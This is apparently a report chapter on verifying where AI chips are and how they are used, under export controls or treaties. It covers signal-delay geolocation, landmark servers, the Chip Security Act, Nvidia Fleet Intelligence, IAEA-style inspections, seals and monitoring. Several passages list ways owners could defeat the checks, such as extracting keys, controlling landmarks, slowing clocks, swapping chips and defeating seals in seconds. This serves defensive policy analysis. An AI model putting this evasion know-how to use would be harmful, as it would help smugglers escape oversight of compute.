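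Power use makes the largest projects hard to conceal. At 1,200 watts each, 100,000 chips would need 120 megawatts before counting cooling and other equipment. A cluster of 2,048 would need about 2.5 megawatts, which could plausibly pass as part of a large factory's ordinary consumption, and 20 chips would need only 24 kilowatts. Satellites and electricity records are therefore most useful for detecting frontier training. Human sources may be the only way to learn about a small secret deployment.

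Agencies can also follow chips through the supply chain. The Tech Portal mentions reports that the US government placed hidden trackers in some shipments of AI chips to catch smugglers. Owners can't attack a tracker they don't know about, as they could a location check built into the chip, but that advantage ends once they start searching for trackers.

#### The nuclear precedent

Aarne and Petrie point to intelligence agencies' work in finding undeclared nuclear sites for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to investigate. One of their examples is Operation Outside the Box, Israel's 2007 attack on a suspected reactor in Syria. It shows that an intelligence agency can find a secret facility, but it is an odd example of support for inspectors. Israel bombed the building before the IAEA knew about it, and Syria had cleared the site by the time inspectors arrived in 2008. The IAEA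 did not conclude until 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor.

Iraq provides examples of both kinds of error. Before the 1991 Gulf War, foreign intelligence services missed much of a large secret uranium-enrichment programme, even though international inspectors were visiting Iraq's declared nuclear sites. In 2002 and 2003, the US and British governments claimed that Iraq was again pursuing nuclear weapons, but searches after the invasion found no active programme.

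False alarms could be common in the search for secret AI data centres, because most large buildings that use a lot of power are something else. Suppose analysts examine 1,000 such buildings, five of which are secret AI data centres. If they flag 80% of the secret data centres and 5% of the other buildings, they will flag four secret data centres and about 50 ordinary buildings. Only about 7% of the flagged buildings would be secret data centres. A government that imposed sanctions on this evidence alone would usually punish the wrong target, so it would need an agreed way to inspect undeclared buildings.

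The accusing state may also be unwilling to explain how it knows, because revealing a satellite's capabilities or an informant's position could mean losing the source. But a rival has little reason to open a building over an accusation made without evidence. Commercial satellite images, trade records and company filings are often less revealing than secret intelligence, but any party to the agreement can check them.

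## Checking where a chip is from signal delay

A register is only useful if someone checks that its entries are still true, and inspectors cannot visit every data centre each week. Timing a signal to a chip and back is a cheap way to confirm that the chip is within a certain distance of a known place. It works best for owners who want to show that they are following the rules. It is much less likely to find a smuggled chip, because the smuggler can keep it offline.

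### How the check works

The check has four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its secret identity key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives.
4. The server checks the signature against the public key in the register and converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

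Each challenge has to be new and unpredictable. An owner who knew tomorrow's challenges could have a chip in Shenzhen sign them today and store the answers on an ordinary computer in Singapore, which could then reply at once.

If c is the speed of light and T is the round-trip time, the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

d ≤ cT/2.

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond (ms), so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to a distance of at most 150 km. Light travels about a third slower in ordinary optical fibre, which gives an estimate of about 100 km per millisecond of round-trip time.

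Suppose a server in Singapore gets a valid reply after 4 ms. The responder must be within 600 km, an area that includes most of peninsular Malaysia and a large part of Sumatra. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 ms. The check therefore rules out Shenzhen easily, but it can't distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Malaysia.

| Round trip | Greatest possible distance | Estimate for ordinary fibre |
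|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 4 ms | 600 km | 400 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 17 ms | 2,550 km | 1,700 km |
| 26 ms | 3,900 km | 2,600 km |

Signal delay can rule out Shenzhen only if the reply arrives in less than 17 ms, the minimum at the speed of light. Over ordinary fibre, a reply from Shenzhen would take at least 26 ms, but an owner could shorten this by using radio links or hollow-core fibre, which carry signals at almost the full speed of light. The fibre figure is still useful for estimating where a chip probably is if its owner isn't trying to evade the check.

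The chip also needs time to sign. If signing takes 3 ms, the measured delay would be consistent with a distance of up to 450 km, even if the chip is in the same room as the server. The server can subtract the shortest time the chip could take to sign, if that time is known. If it subtracts 3 ms but the chip can sign in 1 ms, the owner could keep the chip up to 300 km beyond the calculated limit.

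### Why delay can't make a chip seem nearer

An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply or sending it by a longer route, but no change to the network can make the signal travel faster than light. Relaying the challenge through a computer in Singapore doesn't make a chip in Shenzhen seem to be in Singapore, because the challenge still has to reach Shenzhen and the chip's signature has to travel back.

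*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* treats round-trip time as one-sided evidence, because a fast reply shows that the chip is near the landmark but a slow one does not show that it is far away. If an authority put a landmark in Shenzhen and raised an alarm whenever a chip replied quickly, any owner could evade it by adding a few milliseconds of delay. The authority must instead require each chip to reply quickly to a landmark in a permitted area.

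This rule needs landmarks close to the chips, especially near borders. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a landmark in Hanoi would have to receive a chip's reply within about 0.9 ms to show that the chip is not across the border. That limit includes any signing time that cannot be safely subtracted. A landmark in Singapore could not provide that evidence, however fast the network was.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that an attacker could use unused fibre-optic cables and fast connections to shorten the delay and make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This can only deceive a verifier who calculates distance from ordinary internet speeds. If the verifier assumes that signals on the internet's indirect routes cover 60 km per millisecond of round trip, a chip in Shenzhen with a direct fibre link could reply to Singapore in 26 ms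 and seem to be within 1,560 km. A verifier who uses the speed of light would place it within 3,900 km, a range that includes Shenzhen.

#### Repeating the measurement

Busy networks delay honest replies too, but the server can try again and keep the fastest result. If an honest chip has a 10% chance of replying too late, and the attempts are independent, the chance that five attempts are all too late is 1 in 100,000. For a fleet of 100,000 chips, this would cut false alarms per round of checks from 10,000 to about one. The extra attempts don't help a distant chip, because its signal can't travel faster than light. Congestion can last for hours, though, so the server would have to spread the attempts out.

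#### Using several landmarks

With several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where all their circles overlap. Suppose a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore in 4 ms and to one in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km from Singapore, in 1 ms. The Kuala Lumpur circle has a radius of 150 km and lies entirely inside the Singapore circle, so the Singapore reading doesn't narrow the position any further. The nearest landmark usually provides most of the precision, and the others are useful mainly as a check on it.

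O'Gara and colleagues also describe a method in which software estimates the chip's single most likely position. This estimate is more precise if no one has tampered with the delays, but an owner can shift it by adding different delays for different landmarks. Even then, the true location always stays inside the area where the circles overlap, so a verifier who suspects cheating should rely on the circles.

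### What has to be true

The physics is reliable, so an attacker would look for a weakness elsewhere.

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| The identity key has not left the chip | An ordinary computer near the landmark can answer while the chip is anywhere in the world |
| The landmark is honest | Whoever controls it can report any delay |
| The landmark is where the records place it | The server draws the circle around the wrong place |
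| Nobody can predict the challenge | A nearby computer can send answers that a distant chip signed earlier |
| The chip is switched on and connected | There is no reply, and nobody can tell why |

Key extraction is the most serious of these for an owner with a laboratory, which is why Tee and Happel proposed fingerprints instead of keys. The owner may not need to extract the key if it is stored outside the AI chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest storing each chip's key in a trusted platform module or something similar. Such a module is often a separate component on the server's circuit board, so the owner could leave the board in Singapore and ship the AI chip elsewhere. Storing the key in the AI chip's silicon, as the H100 does, avoids this problem.

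Avellar and Grunewald also point out that an attacker who controls a landmark can falsify the timing without touching the network. The obvious protection is to require fast replies to at least two landmarks with different operators. Under a treaty, rival states could each run their own landmarks and trust a result only if both states' landmarks agreed. The same method can check the landmarks' recorded positions, since a landmark listed in Singapore should reply quickly to others nearby.

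Petrie and colleagues describe a version in which the chip does the timing. The device contacts a landmark, possibly without identifying itself, and measures the delay. It can then sign a limited statement, for example that it is in an allowable area, without revealing where. This protects the owner's privacy but makes the device's clock a target for tampering. If the owner could make that clock run at half speed, a 20 ms round trip would look like 10 ms and the chip would seem half as far away. The clock would therefore have to be inside the secure enclosure.

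#### What silence means

As with an enclosure's "all OK" signal, a missing reply can have an innocent cause. The chip may be in a warehouse, or in a data centre kept offline for security reasons. It may also be in a laboratory where someone is trying to open it, or have been smuggled to Shenzhen. If 1% of a fleet of 100,000 chips were offline at any time, 1,000 replies would be missing from every round of checks.

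Some of these chips have simply failed and will never come back online. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips in which technicians replaced about 0.45% each year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, about 450 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would permanently stop responding each year. The pattern of losses can help distinguish failure from smuggling, because chips usually fail one at a time, while a smuggler is more likely to remove whole servers.

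An authority has to decide how long a chip may go without responding before someone investigates. A short limit leads to many pointless investigations, and a long one gives an owner time to tamper with the chip or move it.

Avellar and Grunewald note that chips can't answer challenges during shipping and storage, so signal-delay checks can't detect diversion in transit. This is a large gap because smuggling typically happens in transit on established trade routes, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A smuggled chip may also never connect to a landmark.

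A register could partly fill the gap by setting a date by which each chip must check in from its approved site. A missed date would flag a shipment even if nobody knew where it was. The delay check would then narrow the search by ruling out each chip that replied from the right place.

### What trials have measured

The published measurements come from small experiments. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports a precision of 79 km for a rented Nvidia B200 in a region with many landmarks, and 298 km for an older V100 whose nearest honest landmark was farther away. Either would often be enough to identify a country, but even 79 km is too coarse to distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across a narrow strait.

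Transformer reports another successful demonstration on Nvidia H100s, with landmarks on Google's ordinary cloud service. Two people familiar with Google's operations told Reuters that the company tracks the location of its own and other AI chips in its data centres for security. Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own version by December 2025, according to TRT World.

These cases are good evidence that the method works when the owner cooperates, but much less evidence that it works when the owner tries to cheat. Nobody seems to have published a false-alarm rate for a large fleet. Even one false alarm per 1,000 chips per day would mean 100 a day in a fleet of 100,000. A convincing trial would run for months across many countries and networks, and would pay a separate team to try to move some chips without the verifier noticing.

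Estimates of when the method could be ready also vary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates it as highly feasible but estimates that it would take two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald include it among methods that could be in use in about a year, and Transformer mentions an estimate of as little as six months. The shorter estimates hold only if a firmware update is enough, because changing the chip's design would take much longer.

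### Compared with satellites, documents and visits

There are other ways to find out where a chip is besides delay checks. The table lists each method's main limits alongside Avellar and Grunewald's ratings of effectiveness. They did not rate satellite positioning.

| Method | Effectiveness | Cost and coverage | How an owner could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | High | Cheap; reaches every compatible chip that is online | Extract a key or take over a landmark |
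| Satellite positioning | Not rated | Precise outdoors; signals too weak inside data centres | Send false radio signals |
| Export documents | Low | Cheap; hard to follow after resale | Forge papers or use shell companies |
| Site visit | High | Expensive; works on chips that are offline | Show inspectors dummy servers |
| Live video | Medium | Cheaper than a visit | Stage the scene or generate false video |
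| Request to return a chip | High | Needs storage and trained staff; works on chips that are offline | Send a replica or another chip with a false serial number |

Satellite positioning, the most familiar of these methods, is poorly suited to this task. A roof antenna would solve the reception problem, but the owner would control the cable from the antenna to the chip and could feed the chip false signals. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, concluded that signal delay is much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to falsify. Resistance to cheating matters more for export control, because the authority usually needs to know only which country a chip is in.

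Timing signals between a chip and several reference servers narrows the chip's location only to a circle hundreds of kilometres wide, and it works only if the chip replies. Comparisons with finding a lost phone can therefore mislead. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) likens the idea to Apple's Find My service, but the account it draws on, from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes this same timing method.

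#### How much it would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Transformer's figures of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each give the same range, but both appear to come from the same IAPS work, so they count as one estimate. If the network served 3.76 million chips, Nvidia's estimated data-centre shipments in 2023, running it would cost about 70 cents to $3.30 per chip per year, which is trivial for a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars.

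A separate study supports the conclusion that the method is cheap. In September 2026, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, found that signal-based checks were the least expensive option, according to Infobae, relaying reporting by MIT Technology Review. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, identifies the study as *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, which examines what location checks can and can't do for export controls.

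The server cost excludes paying the staff who follow up on missing replies. Even the highest estimate for the landmarks is less than 3% of the $450 million the Trump administration requested for BIS, the US export-control agency, for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think this budget would still leave the agency short of resources. They propose running delay checks continuously, using video when something looks wrong, and visiting sites in the most serious cases. The delay checks would then save money by showing the agency which sites need no further checks.

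#### Asking for the chip back

In a return request, an authority picks serial numbers at random and gives each owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. The short deadline limits where the chip could have been, as signal delay does, but far less precisely, because an aeroplane can get from Shenzhen to Singapore in a few hours. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established shipping company, whose records should make it harder to send the chip from the wrong country.

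Unlike delay checks, return requests work on chips that are switched off. If 5% of the chips in a register had been diverted, 60 random requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 20 in 100,000 had been diverted, the chance would be about 1%.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already does part of this. It began as an optional tool for data centres to monitor the health and inventory of their chips. TRT World reported in December 2025 that Nvidia could estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's own servers. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could help against smuggling.

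The customer installs an open-source program on its servers. The program collects data about the chips, without being able to change anything, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says the program works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but offers cryptographic attestation only for the newer two generations. Attestation is important because the owner controls the server and could alter the program to report a false location, so its reports are trustworthy only to the extent that the chip signs them.

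In 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in the tool if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips. The tool remained voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

The wider requirement that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 applies to "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. They would use the tool during BIS audits. Nvidia also said that it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not give a start date, list the generations of chips covered or explain what would happen to a company that refused.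 Nvidia also did not describe how the location check would work during an audit.

The requirement could work against a neocloud that depends on Nvidia for its next order, but it is less useful against a shell company that buys servers once, resells them and disappears. The alleged smuggling schemes mostly involved such intermediaries, and a rule for neoclouds would not obviously apply to them. Coverage is also still small, since the 100,000 chips Nvidia mentions equal about 3% of its estimated data-centre shipments in 2023 alone.

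Nvidia also runs the servers that time the signals, so Fleet Intelligence would have the same political drawback in a treaty as Nvidia's attestation service.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version unanimously in March 2026. The Act's central requirement is that, within a year of it becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks for illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

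The Act defines such a mechanism broadly, to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. One listed option is a periodic audit at the buyer's approved site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also mentions company attestations and signals from the chip. The Act therefore doesn't require anyone to measure signal delay.

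One advantage of this flexibility, according to the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, is that site audits would suit data centres with no outside connection. But it also allows weak methods. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. Company attestations would be weaker still, since a smuggler willing to falsify an invoice could also sign a false statement.

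Sources disagree about who would choose the method. Rehman interprets the text as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which supports the bill, predicts that companies would choose, though the department could demand additional mechanisms. Who chooses could determine whether the Act leads to a network of landmarks or mostly to more paperwork.

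*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), identified other gaps in the 2025 draft. The draft did not specify how to verify a chip's location if someone had compromised the chip's trusted execution environment, or what would happen to users who sent false data. The first gap matters because attacks such as TEE.fail can compromise these environments.

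#### Progress through Congress

By November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed to include it in the final version. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the Act had changed little (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Eastland describes the final requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, which leaves room for methods other than signal delay. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

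#### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, the association and other industry groups had asked Congress for a full technical review first and warned that the measures might cost too much without achieving their goals. Critics also argued that the original 180-day deadline was unrealistic because major chip design changes take two to three years.

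Supporters reply that no new design is needed. James Petrie, one of the main researchers behind flexHEG, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the company's processors already contain the necessary key. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could implement the measures. He described their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request to confirm his account.

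Foster's account is weak evidence by itself, because he wants the bill to pass and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. Nvidia's announcement two and a half weeks later is stronger evidence, because a company that requires its customers to use a location tool can hardly claim that such tools are infeasible. It would be fairer to call them untested, at least against owners who are trying to cheat. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that cheap and workable methods already exist and have commercial uses, but commercial users rarely have a reason to falsify their own tracking data.

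#### Will buyers trust it?

Another objection is that location checks could drive foreign customers away from American chips. China's internet regulator has asked Nvidia whether such features could serve as backdoors, and buyers who share that suspicion might prefer chips from Chinese companies such as Huawei. Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors or remote off switches. A delay check needs neither, and the CAIS Action Fund says the Act explicitly forbids backdoors.

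The objection is weaker against the protocol itself than against a product like Fleet Intelligence. A landmark needs only a signature and the time it took to arrive, neither of which reveals anything about the owner's models or data. Fleet Intelligence also sends Nvidia information about the chips' condition and configuration, which a foreign government might reasonably consider sensitive. Authorities could avoid much of this concern by making the location check a separate program that anyone can inspect and that sends no other data.

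## Inspections and monitoring in data centres

A fast reply to a landmark in Singapore shows that a chip is probably nearby, but it doesn't show whether anyone has opened the chip's enclosure. To find that out, inspectors have to visit data centres and examine a random selection of chips. Between visits, logs, cameras and meters can record when somebody could have tampered with the chips they didn't examine.

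### A random inspection, step by step

Suppose a register lists 100,000 chips and inspectors want to examine 600 of them.

| Step | What the inspectors do | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Draw serial numbers at random from the register | Chips that nobody registered |
| Reach | Get to the racks before the owner can swap anything | A swap during a delay at the entrance |
| Match | Check the serial number and ask the chip to sign a fresh message | A copied key, or tampering that left the key in place |
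| Examine | Compare the enclosure and seals with earlier photographs | A careful repair or a good counterfeit |
| Read the logs | Look for unexplained periods without power | Tampering while the chip was on, or an edited log |
| Remove | Send a few chips to a laboratory | Changes that the laboratory's methods can't reveal |

The owner should not learn which chips the inspectors have chosen until the inspectors arrive. If the owner has altered 1,000 of the 100,000 chips, a sample of 600 will include about six of them. An owner who gets the list a day early has to hide the tampering on only those six, while one who knows only the date of the visit has to hide it on all 1,000.

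An inspector should check a chip's identity by connecting directly to the device, because a computer elsewhere in the building with a copied key could answer a message sent through the owner's network. A timing fingerprint would help expose such a substitute, but neither test shows whether the enclosure is intact.

Examining the chips also disrupts the data centre. In a fleet of NVL72 racks, examining one chip interrupts all four in its tray. If inspectors chose 600 chips at random, nearly all would be in different trays, so the inspectors would interrupt about 2,400 chips. Choosing 150 whole trays at random would interrupt only 600. But if the owner had put all the altered chips together in 1% of the trays, the chance of selecting at least one altered chip would fall from 99.8% to 78%.

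Laboratory study is too expensive for most of the sample. Destroying 600 chips worth $69,000 each would cost $41 million. Destroying ten would cost $690,000, but if 1% of the fleet has been altered, ten random chips have only about a 10% chance of including an altered one, so it makes sense to send the laboratory mostly chips that already look suspicious. The owner and the inspectors should both seal the package, so that neither can swap its contents on the way.

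### What an imperfect inspector can find

Let t be the fraction of chips that someone has altered, and q the probability that an inspector recognises an altered chip. A randomly chosen chip is both altered and recognised with probability tq. If the inspectors examine s chips, and s is small compared with the fleet, the chance that they detect the tampering is about

1 − (1 − tq)<sup>s</sup>.

Nuclear inspectors also treat selection and identification separately. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* lists selection probability and identification probability among the concepts they have to understand.

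Suppose 1% of the chips have been altered (t = 0.01) and inspectors have a 50% chance of spotting the alteration when they examine an altered chip (q = 0.5). If they examine 600 chips, the chance of finding nothing is (1 − tq)<sup>600</sup> = 0.995<sup>600</sup>, or about 5%, so the chance of detection is about 95%. Inspectors who never missed an alteration would need to examine about 300 chips to do as well.

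The next table uses the same sample size and q for a fleet of 100,000. The last column assumes that inspectors draw a new random sample every month, that the altered chips stay in place, and that the inspectors' mistakes are independent of one another.

| Altered chips | Detected in one visit | Detected in twelve monthly visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 5.8% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 95% | More than 99.99% |

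Inspections offer almost no protection if an attacker needs only one altered chip, for example to steal a model. Even if inspectors examined all 100,000 chips, they would have only a 50% chance of recognising the altered one.

Repeated visits raise the chance of detecting 20 chips, but perhaps too slowly. Those chips might finish fine-tuning a model like DeepSeek's V3 in 56 days, and two monthly visits in that time would have an 11% chance of detecting them. More visits also add little if the owner can repair enclosures in a way no inspector knows about.

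q means little without the rate of false alarms. An inspector who tossed a coin for each chip would have a q of 0.5 but would flag about 300 of the 600 chips. A better inspector with the same q who wrongly flagged 1% of intact chips would produce about six false alarms and three correct detections, leaving the laboratory a manageable nine chips to examine.

#### Swapping chips before a visit

If an owner can replace a fraction u of the altered chips with clean ones before the inspectors see them, the formula becomes

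1 − (1 − t(1 − u)q)<sup>s</sup>.

When u is 90%, the 95% chance of detection in the earlier example falls to 26%. If the owner can replace every altered chip, the chance falls to zero, no matter how many chips the inspectors examine.

Swapping an altered chip for a clean one without detection is difficult if the register includes keys and fingerprints, because the clean chip would need the identity of the one it replaced. Reporting the altered chip as failed would be easier, but inspectors can compare reported failures with the expected rate. At a failure rate of 1% a year, a group of 600 chips should have about one failure every two months. If the operator reports several failures on the morning of a visit, the inspectors should ask to see the broken chips.

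### What tests of seals found

Inspectors would probably use seals on rack doors, trays and shipping packages, as well as the enclosure around each chip. A seal doesn't have to be strong, because its purpose is to show that somebody has opened something. The main public evidence on how well seals do this is discouraging, and comes from the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States.

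In the early study *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia reported that they had learned to defeat all 94 seals they examined. Defeating a seal means removing it, then putting it back or replacing it with a counterfeit, without anyone noticing. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) later gave the team's results for 244 designs. Half were in use for critical applications, including 46 for nuclear safeguards.

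| Result for the 244 designs | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat a seal | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Time to devise a successful attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| Tools and supplies for the first attack | $5 | $78 |
| Supplies for each later attack on the same design | 5 cents | 62 cents |

The times exclude practice, which often took much longer. In the earlier cost model for attacks on chips, an ordinary seal would add almost nothing to m, the cost of modifying one more chip, so its value depends almost entirely on how much it raises the probability of detection.

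Spending an extra dollar per seal added an average of only 0.3 seconds to the time it took to defeat one. Electronic seals were not substantially better than cheap mechanical ones, partly because inspectors trusted the electronic reader even when the seal was obviously damaged. An inspector in a data centre could make the same mistake by accepting a chip's valid signature and not looking closely at its enclosure.

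Even tamper-detection specialists did no better than guessing when they were unprepared. At a conference on security seals, the team showed 72 of them some food and drug packages, a few of which a student had quickly tampered with using ordinary materials.

#### Better procedures

The results are less bleak for a well-run inspection programme. Johnston says that about 60% of the attacks have simple and cheap countermeasures, and another 30% have more complicated ones. Many involve changing how people install and check the seals, such as giving inspectors a genuine seal to compare with the one in front of them, which most don't have. But *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) found that users almost never adopted simple changes that could have made their seals far more effective.

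Johnston also proposes a seal that holds a secret number and erases it when it detects an intrusion. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of an intrusion until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide that evidence. With the proposed seal, the intruder has no evidence to remove and would have to guess the erased number. The chance of guessing a two-byte number correctly is 1 in 65,536. Inspectors report the number to their headquarters, which also proves that they checked the seal. A tamper-responsive enclosure that erases its identity key works on the same principle, with a key far too long to guess.

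These tests are old, and the attackers were specialists who could study each design in advance, though a state would have the same advantages. The tests also don't measure how well meshes or enclosure PUFs protect chips, and no one seems to have published a similar series of attacks on sealed AI servers. The inspectors' real q is therefore unknown, and 0.5 is only an illustration.

### What nuclear inspectors do

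The IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, is the closest working model for such inspections. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Its inspectors can't watch all of these places continuously, so they use seals and cameras to maintain "continuity of knowledge". Once they have counted the material in a store, they don't have to count everything again if the seal and video show that nobody has opened the store since.

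According to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, the agency uses about 20,000 metal seals a year, each only once. Inspectors send used seals back for analysis to confirm they are the originals. The COBRA seal is a loop of optical fibre. Closing it randomly cuts some of the strands, which creates a unique pattern of light, and inspectors compare photographs of the pattern from one visit to the next. The IAEA typically puts a COBRA seal and a metal seal on the same object, so an intruder has to defeat both. Some electronic seals record the time and length of every opening and are linked to video cameras.

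These practices address some of the weaknesses the Los Alamos team found, because inspectors have reference images and don't rely on a quick look in the field. A data centre could use a similar combination on its racks. The electronic seal would record each opening, the video would show who opened the door, and the owner would supply a repair record explaining why.

#### Where the comparison fails

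Notice periods that work for a nuclear plant could be much too long for a data centre. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) calls IAEA inspections "hardly surprising", because the standard agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice for some routine inspections and a week for others, though the agency can also make unannounced visits. A day might be too short to hide the misuse of a nuclear facility, but technicians could remove a lot of trays from a data centre in that time. An agreement on chips would therefore need more unannounced visits and a strict limit on how long guards can keep inspectors waiting. The nuclear rule that the state's representatives may accompany inspectors but must not delay them would be useful here.

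Nuclear work also leaves physical traces. Inspectors can swab surfaces and find particles of uranium or plutonium long after someone has moved the material. A forbidden training run leaves no such residue on the chips, and the owner can erase the logs and data, so inspectors who miss the violation while it is happening may find nothing later.

Data centre inspectors would also have less time to detect a violation than nuclear inspectors do. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that the agency estimates how long a state would take to complete each possible route to a nuclear weapon, and inspects the shorter routes more intensively. Its shortest category is "two years or less". Annual inspections of data centres could miss several training runs as long as V3's.

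Nuclear sampling also has an agreed target, called a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material needed for one bomb. Chips have no equivalent. As the detection table shows, a plan designed to find 1,000 altered chips would usually miss 20, so the parties would have to decide which violations they most wanted to catch before choosing a sample size.

Inspecting a data centre could also take longer than inspecting a nuclear site. The IAEA reports that 2,975 verifications in one year took 14,066 days in the field, or about 4.7 days each. If examining a chip took 20 minutes, one inspector would need 25 eight-hour days to examine a sample of 600. Frequent repairs would add to this, because someone has to replace and record a seal each time a technician opens a rack, whereas a store of used nuclear fuel can stay closed for years.

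Both kinds of inspection depend on continued access. In September 2025 the IAEA's director general said the June attacks on nuclear installations in Iran had led to a complete suspension of inspections there. If inspectors lost access to a data centre for several months, they would have to treat every chip in it as possibly altered, unless cameras or logs outside the owner's control had kept recording.

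### Monitoring between visits

#### Power logs

A device's power log would be harder to falsify if the device wrote a signed and numbered entry every few minutes while running. If it stopped at 10:00 on Monday and restarted at 16:00 on Friday, the log would have a gap of more than four days. If the owner deleted an entry, its number would be missing.

The device needs a reliable clock, or the owner could make a week without power look like a minute. Petrie and Aarne include accurate timekeeping among the design goals for flexHEG, because some rules depend on time. Someone outside the data centre should also store copies of the log, so that an attacker who gets into the enclosure later can't rewrite earlier entries.

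Most gaps will have innocent causes, such as repairs and software faults. An inspectorate could ignore gaps of less than an hour and ask for evidence about the rest. This would miss software flaws, as well as any attack that took less than an hour or worked while the chip was running.

#### Cameras

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a trusted party could install tamper-resistant cameras to watch the clusters. They think cameras could supplement inspections and would be easier to extend to many sites. If the cameras sign each image, the owner can't replace the video with an old recording without getting the signing key. The owner could still put a picture in front of the lens, so a second camera should watch the first, or the images should have to show a light that flashes in an unpredictable pattern.

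People or software also have to check the images. A thousand cameras each taking a picture every five seconds would produce more than 17 million pictures a day. Software could discard those without movement and compare the rest with the repair records and electronic seals. If a technician appeared at a rack with no scheduled repair, the software would flag it within hours, whereas an inspector might not arrive for a month. But cameras can't see inside a tray, so a technician could make a forbidden change during a genuine repair.

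#### Power and network measurements

A power meter outside the chips provides evidence that doesn't depend on their cryptographic keys. Removing a tray of four chips from an NVL72 rack reduces the rack's chip power by up to 4.8 kilowatts, or 5.6%, which a meter on the rack should detect. In a building with 100,000 chips, the same change is 0.004% and would be lost in ordinary fluctuations, so the meters have to be on individual racks. Even there, a lower reading could mean that chips are idle, and an owner could hide a removal by installing a heater that uses the same amount of power.

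A heater doesn't exchange data, so network measurements can help expose it. They can also reveal an undeclared connection between clusters. For a model with 72 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, exchanging all the parameters once would transfer 144 gigabytes. But compression could make the transfer much smaller, and the owner could carry data out on a disk or use a cable that the inspectors didn't know about. The measurements are most useful if inspectors have already traced all the cables in the building.

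There is less evidence for these methods than for seals. The flexHEG power-measurement prototype shows that a retrofitted device can collect power readings, but not that it can withstand an owner's attempts to falsify them.

#### Protecting the owner's secrets

Measurements that help inspectors could also help a competitor or a rival state. Rapid changes in power use can reveal something about a workload, and the volume of network traffic can indicate a model's size. Aarne and Petrie insist that cameras must not leak any information about the computations.

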